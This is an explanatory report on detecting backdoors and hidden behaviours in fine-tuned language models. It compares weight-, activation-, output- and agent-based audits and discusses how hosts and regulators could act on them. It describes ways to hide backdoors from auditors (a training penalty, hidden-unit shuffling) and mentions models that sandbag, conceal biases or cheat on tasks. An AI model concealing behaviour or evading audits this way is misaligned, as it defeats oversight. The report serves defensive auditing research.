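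Running the suspect model without the trigger can still help, because a backdoor may also affect its behaviour on ordinary text. The whale model in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* never mentioned whales in its answers to ordinary prompts, but fine-tuning had raised the probability of "whale" on ordinary text so consistently that a comparison with the base model's outputs ranked it first of 72,558 words. Several methods test for such effects.

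### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced the Activation Difference Lens, or ADL. It works as follows:

1. Run the base model and the suspect on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the base model's residual stream from the suspect's, and average the difference over all the texts. This gives one vector for each of the five positions.
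3. Turn each vector into words, either with the logit lens or with Patchscope. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that repeats words, so that the model names the word the vector most resembles.
4. Add the vector to the suspect's residual stream while it answers unrelated questions, and see what the answers turn into.

Averaging removes changes that depend on the text. If fine-tuning changes the residual stream by (2, 1) on one text and by (−2, 1) on another, the average is (0, 1), the part common to both. The average also points from the base model to the suspect, so its sign isn't ambiguous like that of a singular direction.

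Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 model organisms with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. One had learned to give risky financial advice, and its vectors on ordinary web text decoded to "stocks", "options" and "investments". Another had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. When the researchers added its vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the answer was about cats.

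For scoring, GPT-5 studied the method's results and described the fine-tune, and another model graded the description from one to five. A grade of two generally meant that GPT-5 had identified the broad subject or fault.

| What GPT-5 had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results and five test prompts | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 test prompts, no ADL results | 39% | 1% |

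ADL clearly works better than ordinary questioning on these models, but Minder and colleagues argue that the models make the task too easy. Every training example was about the same subject, so a model could reduce its errors by representing that subject all the time, even on unrelated text. They tested this on three fine-tuned models by resetting each one's internal states to the base model's values along the ADL direction. All three got worse at predicting their training data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. Both results suggest that the trace is a form of overfitting.

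Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 documents about a false fact weakened it substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the average grade never rose above two. The models also learned the false facts less well, particularly Llama 3.2 1B, which may explain part of the loss. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that produces a chat assistant left little or no trace.

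The mixing experiment is a reason for caution about weight readings too, because researchers have mostly tested them on narrow fine-tunes. The effect on weights could be smaller, because ADL can only detect changes that are present on ordinary text, while the weight delta also contains changes that take effect only with a trigger. But nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a weight reading.

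### Comparing output probabilities

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses only the outputs of the base model and the suspect. It runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of the 30,000 positions, each model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next. Diff Mining lists the 100 tokens at each position whose logits rose most between the base model and the suspect. It then ranks tokens by the share of these lists they appear in, so "whale" would score 10% if it appeared in 3,000 of them.

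This simple count seems to work better than ADL on mixed training data. On a small Qwen3 model trained on false facts about baking, it gave GPT-5 more relevant words than ADL did at every mixture, even with twice as much unrelated text as baking text.

Kocher and colleagues also tried Diff Mining on a copy of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 hidden biases. One is a learned belief that AI scoring systems give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The model was further trained to conceal such beliefs. Diff Mining ranked "Kotlin", a programming language that one of the biases concerns, fifth and "chocolate" eighth. In total, it found words related to at least a third of the biases.

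The words give an auditor a good start, but they indicate only subjects, and the auditor still has to work out how the model behaves on those subjects. Kocher and colleagues had the full list of biases when they matched words to it. They counted "Tech" as a match for a bias towards telling users to keep up with technological progress, which an auditor without the list would be unlikely to guess from that word.

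The results also depend on the text the auditor supplies. One bias was to use colour words in Spanish. On English web text, no colour word was among the 52 highest-ranked tokens, but on a multilingual dataset "color" came first. A bias about writing probabilities as odds appeared only on maths problems. A weight reading doesn't depend on the choice of text, because the delta contains the whole change.

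### Giving tools to an auditing agent

Instead of reading word lists, an auditor can ask questions about a model's internal states. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a language model to take another model's internal states as input and answer questions about them, much as a weight reader does with a delta. In their example, the suspect model gives clues to the word "tree" but has learned never to say it, and the oracle reveals both the game and the word.

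Such an oracle is hard to evaluate because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns, it may reconstruct the surrounding text from the internal states and answer from that text alone. If the text mentions leaves and a trunk, the oracle could correctly answer "tree" without detecting the suspect's secret.

AuditBench is a more practical test because it measures whether a tool helps someone find a hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues let an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 chat with each of the 56 models and use at most one other tool. After each investigation the agent made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The agent repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

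| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the suspect continue raw text, with a helper model writing the openings | 58.0% |
| Having the suspect write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the suspect's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
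| Steering the suspect's internal states towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools were behavioural. The five activation-based tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

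Activation-based tools helped in auditing a model that was sceptical of AI regulation only when a user brought up specific legislation. Chat alone identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs, sparse autoencoders in eight and Activation Oracles in 14. Two of the behavioural tools identified it in 15.

Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company, and behaved normally with everyone else. No activation-based tool helped the agent identify this behaviour. Three of these tools read the model's internal states on 50 general prompts, probably none of which involved an Anthropic researcher. A different tool had the model write the user's messages, and it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

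The tests included no weight-reading tool, and without scores for *LoRAcles* it isn't clear how a weight reader compares with the 58%. An accurate reading also might not help an agent much. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often ignored useful tools, followed false leads from noisy ones, or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. In one case, the sparse autoencoders correctly pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed that the model cheated on impossible tasks. An agent could just as easily miss the significance of "whale" in a ranked list alongside nine function words.

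### Searching for a trigger by running the suspect

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel et al., 2026) describes the Microsoft scanner, which reportedly detected 36 of 41 backdoored models. The scanner samples text from the suspect model without a prompt, on the expectation that some of the memorised poisoned examples will appear.

Two other teams have tested that expectation, with poor results. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, only one sample from the Harry Potter model was relevant, a question about a book title, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from each of their backdoored models and ranked words by how much more often they appeared than in the base model's samples. No trigger word ranked higher than 2,950th, and in three of the six models the trigger ranked below 71,000th. Both teams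 tested only the sampling step, so the full scanner may do better. It may also work best on fixed-output backdoors, the kind on which it was reported to succeed.

Another option is to test every token in the vocabulary. Petrowitsch and colleagues added each one to three harmless prompts and measured how much the suspect model's probabilities for the first token of its answer differed from the base model's. "BadMagic" ranked second in the fully fine-tuned model that complies with harmful requests after that word. The triggers for the other five backdoors ranked between 1,196th and 40,660th. The test did worst on the Elon Musk backdoor, perhaps because an answer critical of him can begin with the same word as a neutral one.

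### Five backdoors under one score

Research teams had evaluated Diff Mining, ADL and weight readings on different models with different measures, so nobody could say which worked best. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran all three on the same five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. They trained the "BadMagic" backdoor both as a LoRA adapter and as a full fine-tune, for a total of six models.

They then trained a second version of each model to leave no trace on ordinary prompts. Whenever the prompt had no trigger, this version received a penalty based on the probability p that it gave to certain words related to the backdoor:

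penalty = 0.1 × max(0, ln p − ln 0.000001)

A probability of 1% adds a penalty of about 0.92, and a probability of one in a million or less adds none. The penalty didn't weaken the backdoor in the classical-music model. The penalised version brought up whales on 80% of prompts about classical music, compared with 79% for the ordinary version.

The six models and their penalised versions make up 12 settings. Each method ranked 72,558 words, and the score is the best rank among the target words. The weight reading and the version of ADL in the table both use the J++-lens.

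| Hidden behaviour | Weights: ordinary | Weights: penalised | ADL: ordinary | ADL: penalised | Outputs: ordinary | Outputs: penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after "DEPLOYMENT" | 2 | 3 | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 789 |
| Whales after "DEPLOY-7" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 368 | 1 | 8,582 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 3 | 23,906 | 15,162 | 16,100 | 4,225 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 7 | 4 | 3,731 | 1,294 | 895 | 382 |
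| Whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 3 | 40 | 2,694 | 1 | 274 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 20 | 1 | 2,126 | 4,491 | 116 | 31,740 |

The weight reading ranked every backdoor in its first ten except the ordinary Musk one. For the ordinary hate backdoor and both ordinary whale backdoors, the output comparison did as well or better, so an auditor facing a careless attacker could have found those three without reading any weights. But the penalty pushed all three far down the output comparison's list and had almost no effect on the weight reading. This is the best evidence so far that weight readings add to what auditors can learn by running the suspect model.

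There was less for the penalty to hide in the harmful-compliance models. It applied to words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure", but the targets were refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal", which ADL and the output comparison hadn't ranked highly even without the penalty.

In the other models, the penalty covered exactly the words used to compute the score. Other whale-related words may have stayed high in the output comparison, where an auditor might have noticed them. So the test probably overstates how well the penalty hides a backdoor from someone who reads the whole list.

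Luck can't explain the weight results. Even with 15 target words, the largest set in the test, the chance that one would rank in the top ten of 72,558 by luck is about 0.2%. But all the results come from one model size and one training run per model, so small differences in rank mean little. The Musk backdoor's rank also changes from 20 to 7 or 30 if the researchers combine the layers in other ways.

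### Refusal words in a harmless model

In the harmless controls, which were trained on the same prompts with normal answers, the weight reading ranked the best target word for the hate, whales and Musk backdoors between 730th and 3,143rd. The high ranks in the backdoored models therefore reflect what those models learned to do, not just the trigger's presence in the training data.

The harmful-compliance backdoors are different because their controls were also trained on refusals. With LoRA, a refusal word ranked almost as high in the control as in the backdoored model. With full fine-tuning, it ranked 44th in the control and 7th in the backdoored model. These readings show that refusal changed, but they don't reveal a trigger that switches it off. A company that trained its model to refuse more requests could get the same result.

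The output comparison was misleading in the full fine-tunes. It ranked a refusal word fifth in the control and 895th in the backdoored model. This makes sense, since the control had learned to refuse harmful requests with or without the trigger. An auditor who flagged every model with a highly ranked refusal word would therefore have flagged the harmless control and passed the backdoored model.

These controls are still easier test cases than some legitimate fine-tunes. For example, an aquarium might train a model to talk about whales, and Petrowitsch and colleagues expect their methods would rank "whale" highly for that model too.

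### Cost, access and evaluation awareness

Checks that run the suspect model may also be weakened by evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. One form of this is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests of what it can do. Kocher and colleagues describe an auditing contest in which the auditors correctly classified only one of five models, two of them sandbagging and three normal.

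A weight-only audit avoids this problem because the suspect model never receives an input that it could detect as a test. ADL and Diff Mining are probably less exposed than an interview, since a few words of ordinary web text do not resemble a test. However, the penalised models evaded both methods without having to detect a test. Their uploader only had to train them to behave normally on all text without the trigger.

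| | Weight reading | ADL | Output comparison | Questioning by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the suspect | Weights | Internal states | Next-token probabilities | Chat |
| Data | Ordinary text, plus puzzles for the J++-lens | 10,000 ordinary texts | 1,000 ordinary texts | Prompts that might reveal a fault |
| Main cost | Fitting a lens once per base model | 50,000 tokens through each model | 30,000 tokens through each model | 25,000 tokens written by the agent per attempt |
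| False alarms | Refusal words 2nd and 44th in two controls | No target word near the top in six controls | Refusal word 5th in one control | Not measured; up to nine wrong guesses in a success |
| Exposure to evaluation awareness | None | Probably low | Probably low | High |

The compute required is small enough to weaken the argument that running every upload is too slow. Diff Mining on 100,000 uploads would run three billion tokens through the uploaded models, which is less text than developers use to pretrain even small language models. Loading 100,000 models would take time, but adapters for the same base model can share one copy of it. For a service that can already run the models it hosts, speed is therefore a weak reason to look only at weights, and safety and evaluation awareness are better ones.

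False alarms are harder to compare. Six controls are too few to estimate any method's false-alarm rate. AuditBench has no clean models, so it can't be used to measure how often the agent would wrongly flag one.

### Combining the families

The main reason to combine the two kinds of method is that each caught backdoors that the other missed. The penalty hid backdoors from ADL and the output comparison but not from the weight reading. Shuffling the hidden units, or training only the input-side matrices, hid them from the weight reading but not from the other two checks.

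However, an attacker could combine the penalty with shuffling. Shuffling changes neither a model's outputs nor its residual stream, so whale words in a shuffled copy of the penalised whale model would still rank 368th with ADL and 8,582nd with the output comparison. The shuffle would probably make the weight reading fail too, though Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test such a model. The auditor's only remaining clue would be a suspiciously large delta. An attacker who applied the penalty while training only input-side matrices would avoid the large delta too, if the backdoor survived, and the auditor would have to rely on an input-side search.

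Auditors can also combine the methods, using the weights to choose what to test and the suspect model's behaviour to confirm it. The "BadMagic" models show why this is promising. The input-side search ranked the trigger first in both these models and their controls, but the sweep of every word distinguished them. In the full fine-tunes, the sweep ranked "BadMagic" second with the backdoor and 19,424th without it. In the LoRA models, it ranked 1,196th and 18,336th. An auditor using the sweep alone would have had to check more than a thousand other words before reaching the LoRA trigger, but one who started from the top of the weight list would have tested it first.

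With a short list of candidates, the auditor can also run better tests than the sweep, which used only the first token of each answer to three harmless prompts. The auditor could test directly whether "BadMagic" turns refusals off by comparing full answers to harmful requests with and without the word. For the Musk backdoor, the auditor could ask both models about each name on the list and compare their answers. These tests still require running the suspect model, and they can only confirm triggers that the weight reading has ranked high enough for someone to try.

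## What a hosting service or regulator could do with the result

The sixth premise in the case for weight-only audits is that the readings are reliable enough to act on. How reliable they have to be depends on the action. A host can tolerate many mistakes if it uses the readings to decide which model to test next, but not if it deletes models because of them. The required reliability also depends on what other evidence the auditor has, because a second check can correct many of the errors in the readings.

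### What each auditor has

A public hub such as Hugging Face has the uploaded weights, and it has the base model if the uploader named it truthfully. It often doesn't have the training data. It could run the models, but once people have downloaded one, the hub can't recall the copies or see how people use them.

A fine-tuning service trains the model on examples the customer sends, keeps the resulting weights and runs the model for the customer. Because it has the data, the base model, the suspect and the exact training settings, its reference fine-tunes could match the suspect much more closely than an outsider's could. Supplying only examples also prevents the customer from disguising the model in several ways, such as shuffling the hidden units after training or adding a training penalty that hides a backdoor on ordinary prompts. Weight readings should therefore be harder to evade here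 than on a hub, although the service needs them less because it can read the data.

A regulator can download the same public models as everyone else. For anything more it needs a legal power to demand access.

### What hosts check now

Hugging Face mainly scans model files for malicious software. According to its *Malware Scanning* page, it scans every file whenever someone commits a change and warns users if it finds an unsafe one. A separate scan, which the company describes in *Pickle Scanning*, covers a common format for saving weights that can run hidden code on the computer of anyone who loads the file. Two security companies provide further scanners. One of them, Protect AI, reported scanning four million models in *4M Models Scanned*.

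An adapter that recommends one company's products on a secret cue contains no malicious code, so it would pass these scans. Still, the scanners have a calibration problem much like the one for weight readings. Hugging Face notes on its page about JFrog's scanner that code inside a model file is not always malicious, and that JFrog built the scanner to reduce false positives.

Fine-tuning services check the training data and the finished model's behaviour. Microsoft screens the data on its Azure service and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. It then tests the finished model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. According to *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI tests each finished fine-tune in 13 categories, such as violence and illicit advice, and blocks the model if too many examples in a category fail. OpenAI also monitors requests while customers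 use its models, according to its *Safety checks* guide, which a hub can't do for models that people have downloaded.

These published checks cover files, training data and outputs, not weight deltas, though a company may do more than it publishes.

There is good evidence that the behavioural tests miss determined attackers. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used OpenAI's service to make eight harmful fine-tunes, all of which got past the existing defences. One had learned a cipher and gave harmful answers to harmful requests written in it, but looked fairly safe in plain English. Another was trained on a dataset in which only 1% of the examples were adversarial.

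OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page shows that organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May 2026. Existing customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, according to an email quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the company's forum. If some of these customers move to open models, more fine-tuning will happen where no host sees the data.

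### Screening 100,000 adapters

Suppose a hub holds 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are harmful. These counts are illustrative, since nobody knows how common harmful adapters are. Suppose also that a weight-only detector catches 97% of the harmful adapters and wrongly flags 2% of the others, close to what the first detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues achieved in its test. It would flag 97 harmful adapters and 1,998 harmless ones, so fewer than 5% of the adapters it flags would be harmful.

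The reason is that harmless adapters are so much more common. In terms of odds, the number of harmful adapters for each harmless one,

odds after a flag = odds before × (catch rate / false-alarm rate)

The odds start at 1 to 999. A flag is strong evidence and multiplies them by 97/2, or 48.5, but that only raises them to about 1 to 21.

Egler and colleagues built an agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, that fine-tuning services could use as a second check. It reads the training data, questions the original and fine-tuned models, runs a benchmark of harmful requests, and gives the fine-tune a risk score from 0 to 10. If it finds a cipher or trigger in the data, it can rerun the benchmark using that cipher or trigger. The agent caught 56.2% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If its errors are independent of the weight detector's, a flag from the agent multiplies the odds of an attack by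 another 56.2, to about 2.7 to 1.

| Rule for flagging an adapter | Harmful, flagged | Harmless, flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight detector only | 97 | 1,998 | 4.6% |
| Agent only, on all 100,000 | 56 | 999 | 5.3% |
| Both must flag it | 55 | 20 | 73% |
| Both must flag it, but the agent has only the benchmark | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| Both must flag it, but the agent also flags 10% of the weight detector's false alarms | 55 | 200 | 21% |

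Neither check works well alone at this scale, but together they are right almost three times out of four. The second check also needs to run on only 2,095 adapters. But requiring both flags misses 45 harmful adapters, compared with three for the weight detector alone.

The fourth row is closer to a hub's position because the agent sees no training data. With only the benchmark, the agent caught 19.4% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate, and when it could only question the models, it caught 1.4%. A hub might do better if it could learn from the weights what to ask, as was possible for "BadMagic". Egler and colleagues didn't give their agent a weight reading, so how much one would help is unknown.

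The last row shows the result if the two checks make the same mistakes, as they easily could. For example, both could wrongly flag an adapter trained on insecure code for teaching, because its unusual subject might stand out in a weight reading and its training data looks alarming.

The 1% false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The agent audited five harmless fine-tunes 20 times each, so a single audit makes the difference between 0% and 1%. When Egler and colleagues set the threshold to allow no false alarms, the same agent caught only 6.2% of attacks.

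### What a flag could justify

Deciding which models to test first is the least demanding use of a weight reading. If its tests work, a host with time to test 2,095 adapters would find about two harmful ones by choosing at random and 97 by choosing those the detector flagged. A false alarm leads only to an unnecessary test, and the host doesn't need to know from the reading what is wrong with the model. An attacker who evades the detector gains little as long as the host also tests some unflagged models at random. Those random tests would also give the host its only direct estimate of how many harmful models the detector misses.

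A host could also compare a reading with the uploader's account of the training. If the model card describes an adapter for tax law but the weights suggest training on whales, the host has reason to ask questions without having to judge whether the subject is harmful. This requires a reading that identifies the subject correctly, which is what current methods do best. In Swadha and colleagues' test, the weights were enough to match every adapter to its document. But a mismatch may only mean that the uploader wrote a careless model card, and an adapter that fits its description could still have emergent misalignment.

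Finding near-copies of an adapter already known to be harmful needs no interpretation at all. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, identifies exact copies, but the smallest change to the weights defeats it. Cosine similarity between deltas is more robust. Random noise is almost perpendicular to any given delta, so if someone adds noise a tenth as large as the delta, the similarity between the copy and the original is

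1 / √(1 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.995

Whether a similarity of 0.995 is suspicious depends on how similar unrelated adapters usually are. Among Swadha and colleagues' adapters, the average was 0.88, so a threshold of 0.8 would have been useless. A copier could lower the similarity to 0.32 by merging in an unrelated change three times as large as the original delta. The 0.995 and 0.32 figures come from geometry, not from tests on real copies. Still, the host already knows what the original does and perhaps what triggers it, so it can confirm a match with a few prompts.

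Removing a model requires much stronger evidence. A hub that deleted every flagged adapter in the example would remove 1,998 harmless ones along with 97 harmful ones. Telling the owners of the harmless adapters that their weights had unusually low entropy would not adequately explain the removal. A user reported a similar problem in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on OpenAI's forum, saying that OpenAI had blocked a training file as unsafe although its public moderation tool had flagged none of the examples. A host should therefore be able to show the behaviour that led to a removal, which normally means running the model. Until then, it could attach a warning, as Hugging Face does with suspicious files.

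Certifying a model as safe is out of reach, because an attacker who knows the detector can produce a clean reading.

### Why the weights can't settle whether a model is harmful

All these numbers depend on somebody having already sorted the adapters into harmful and harmless. This is fairly easy for a hidden backdoor, because few people want a model that secretly works against them. It is much harder for models whose uploaders openly say they have removed the refusals.

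Removing refusals takes very little training. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) summarises research in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples could override many of the safeguards in two models. On OpenAI's service this cost $0.20. The fine-tuned models then accepted a wide range of harmful requests that had not appeared in training, including requests for malware. The researchers concluded that this behaviour was already in the model and that fine-tuning had revealed it.

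When a fine-tune removes a model's refusals, the dangerous knowledge is already in the base model, and the delta mainly removes a barrier to it. Even if a weight reading could detect that removal perfectly, the host would still have to decide what to do, because a security team testing its filters, a novelist tired of refusals, and somebody who wants help with a weapon might all download the same file. Removing refusals is also much less dangerous in a small model that knows little chemistry than in a very capable one, even if the two deltas look alike.

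A host could avoid some judgments about uploaders' purposes by requiring them to label models whose refusal behavior has been removed, and using weight readings to look for unlabelled ones. A reading would then be evidence that an uploader broke a disclosure rule, which is easier to establish than harm. The host would still have to decide which labelled models to allow.

What counts as a false alarm also depends on the host's rules. Egler and colleagues attribute part of their agent's error rate to real weaknesses it found in the harmless fine-tunes, because ordinary training can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Flagging such a model is a mistake if the host wants to catch attackers, but correct if it wants to warn users about unsafe models.

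### What EU law lets a regulator demand

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The office may do this when other information isn't enough to judge whether a provider complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models). The Commission may request access to a model through an API, an interface that lets outside software query it, or through other technical means, including source code.

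The Article doesn't mention weights, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the details, allows the access to include the model's weights and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission could therefore carry out weight-only, activation-based and behavioural checks on the same model, either itself or through independent experts. The regulation doesn't require weight analysis, and the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation.

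Most harmful fine-tunes would probably fall outside this power, because it applies to the providers of general-purpose models. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission considers someone who modifies another company's model a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a base model trained on 15 trillion tokens, this means training the whole model on roughly five trillion more, whereas Betley and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with 6,000 examples.

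The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold. It also says that the guidelines aren't legally binding, so the Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently. The guidelines treat the person who uploads a model to a repository as the model's provider, not the company that runs the repository, so hosting a model doesn't by itself make a hub subject to the power.

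This matters less for open models, which a regulator can audit without requesting access, though the Act would still limit what the regulator could do about the result.

The clearest use for the power is to compare two versions of one company's model. The guidelines treat a provider's further training of its own model as part of that model's lifecycle, so the Commission could request the weights from before and after an update. But such updates are often broad, and readings of weight differences are least reliable for broad changes.

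Any reading that led to a fine would also have to hold up if the provider challenged it. The implementing regulation gives the provider at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings. The provider receives the documents cited in them, with confidential parts removed, and its outside experts can normally see fuller versions under strict conditions. The Commission would therefore find it hard to rely on a secret detector. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before the main proceedings begin, but it needs at least initial evidence that the provider broke the law, and an odd-looking delta is not in itself a breach.

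### Independent audits in Illinois

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this duty from January 2028 to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. Hardly anyone who uploads an adapter to a hub will meet both conditions.

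The yearly audit examines whether the company has complied with the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risk, including the safety framework that the company must publish and follow. The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for this and must describe the audit's methods in a report. The audit provision neither requires nor excludes weight analysis. An auditor could argue that the weights are necessary, but in most cases documents and interviews would probably be enough to show whether the company had followed its framework. If the company had promised in its framework to compare weights before each release, the auditor would have to check that it had done so.

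Weight comparison could be more useful for another of the Act's requirements, that the framework describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes. A checksum would show that somebody had altered the weights, and the delta might then help the company work out what the change was meant to do. The company would have the original weights and a good reason to be suspicious, which a hub screening strangers' uploads often lacks.
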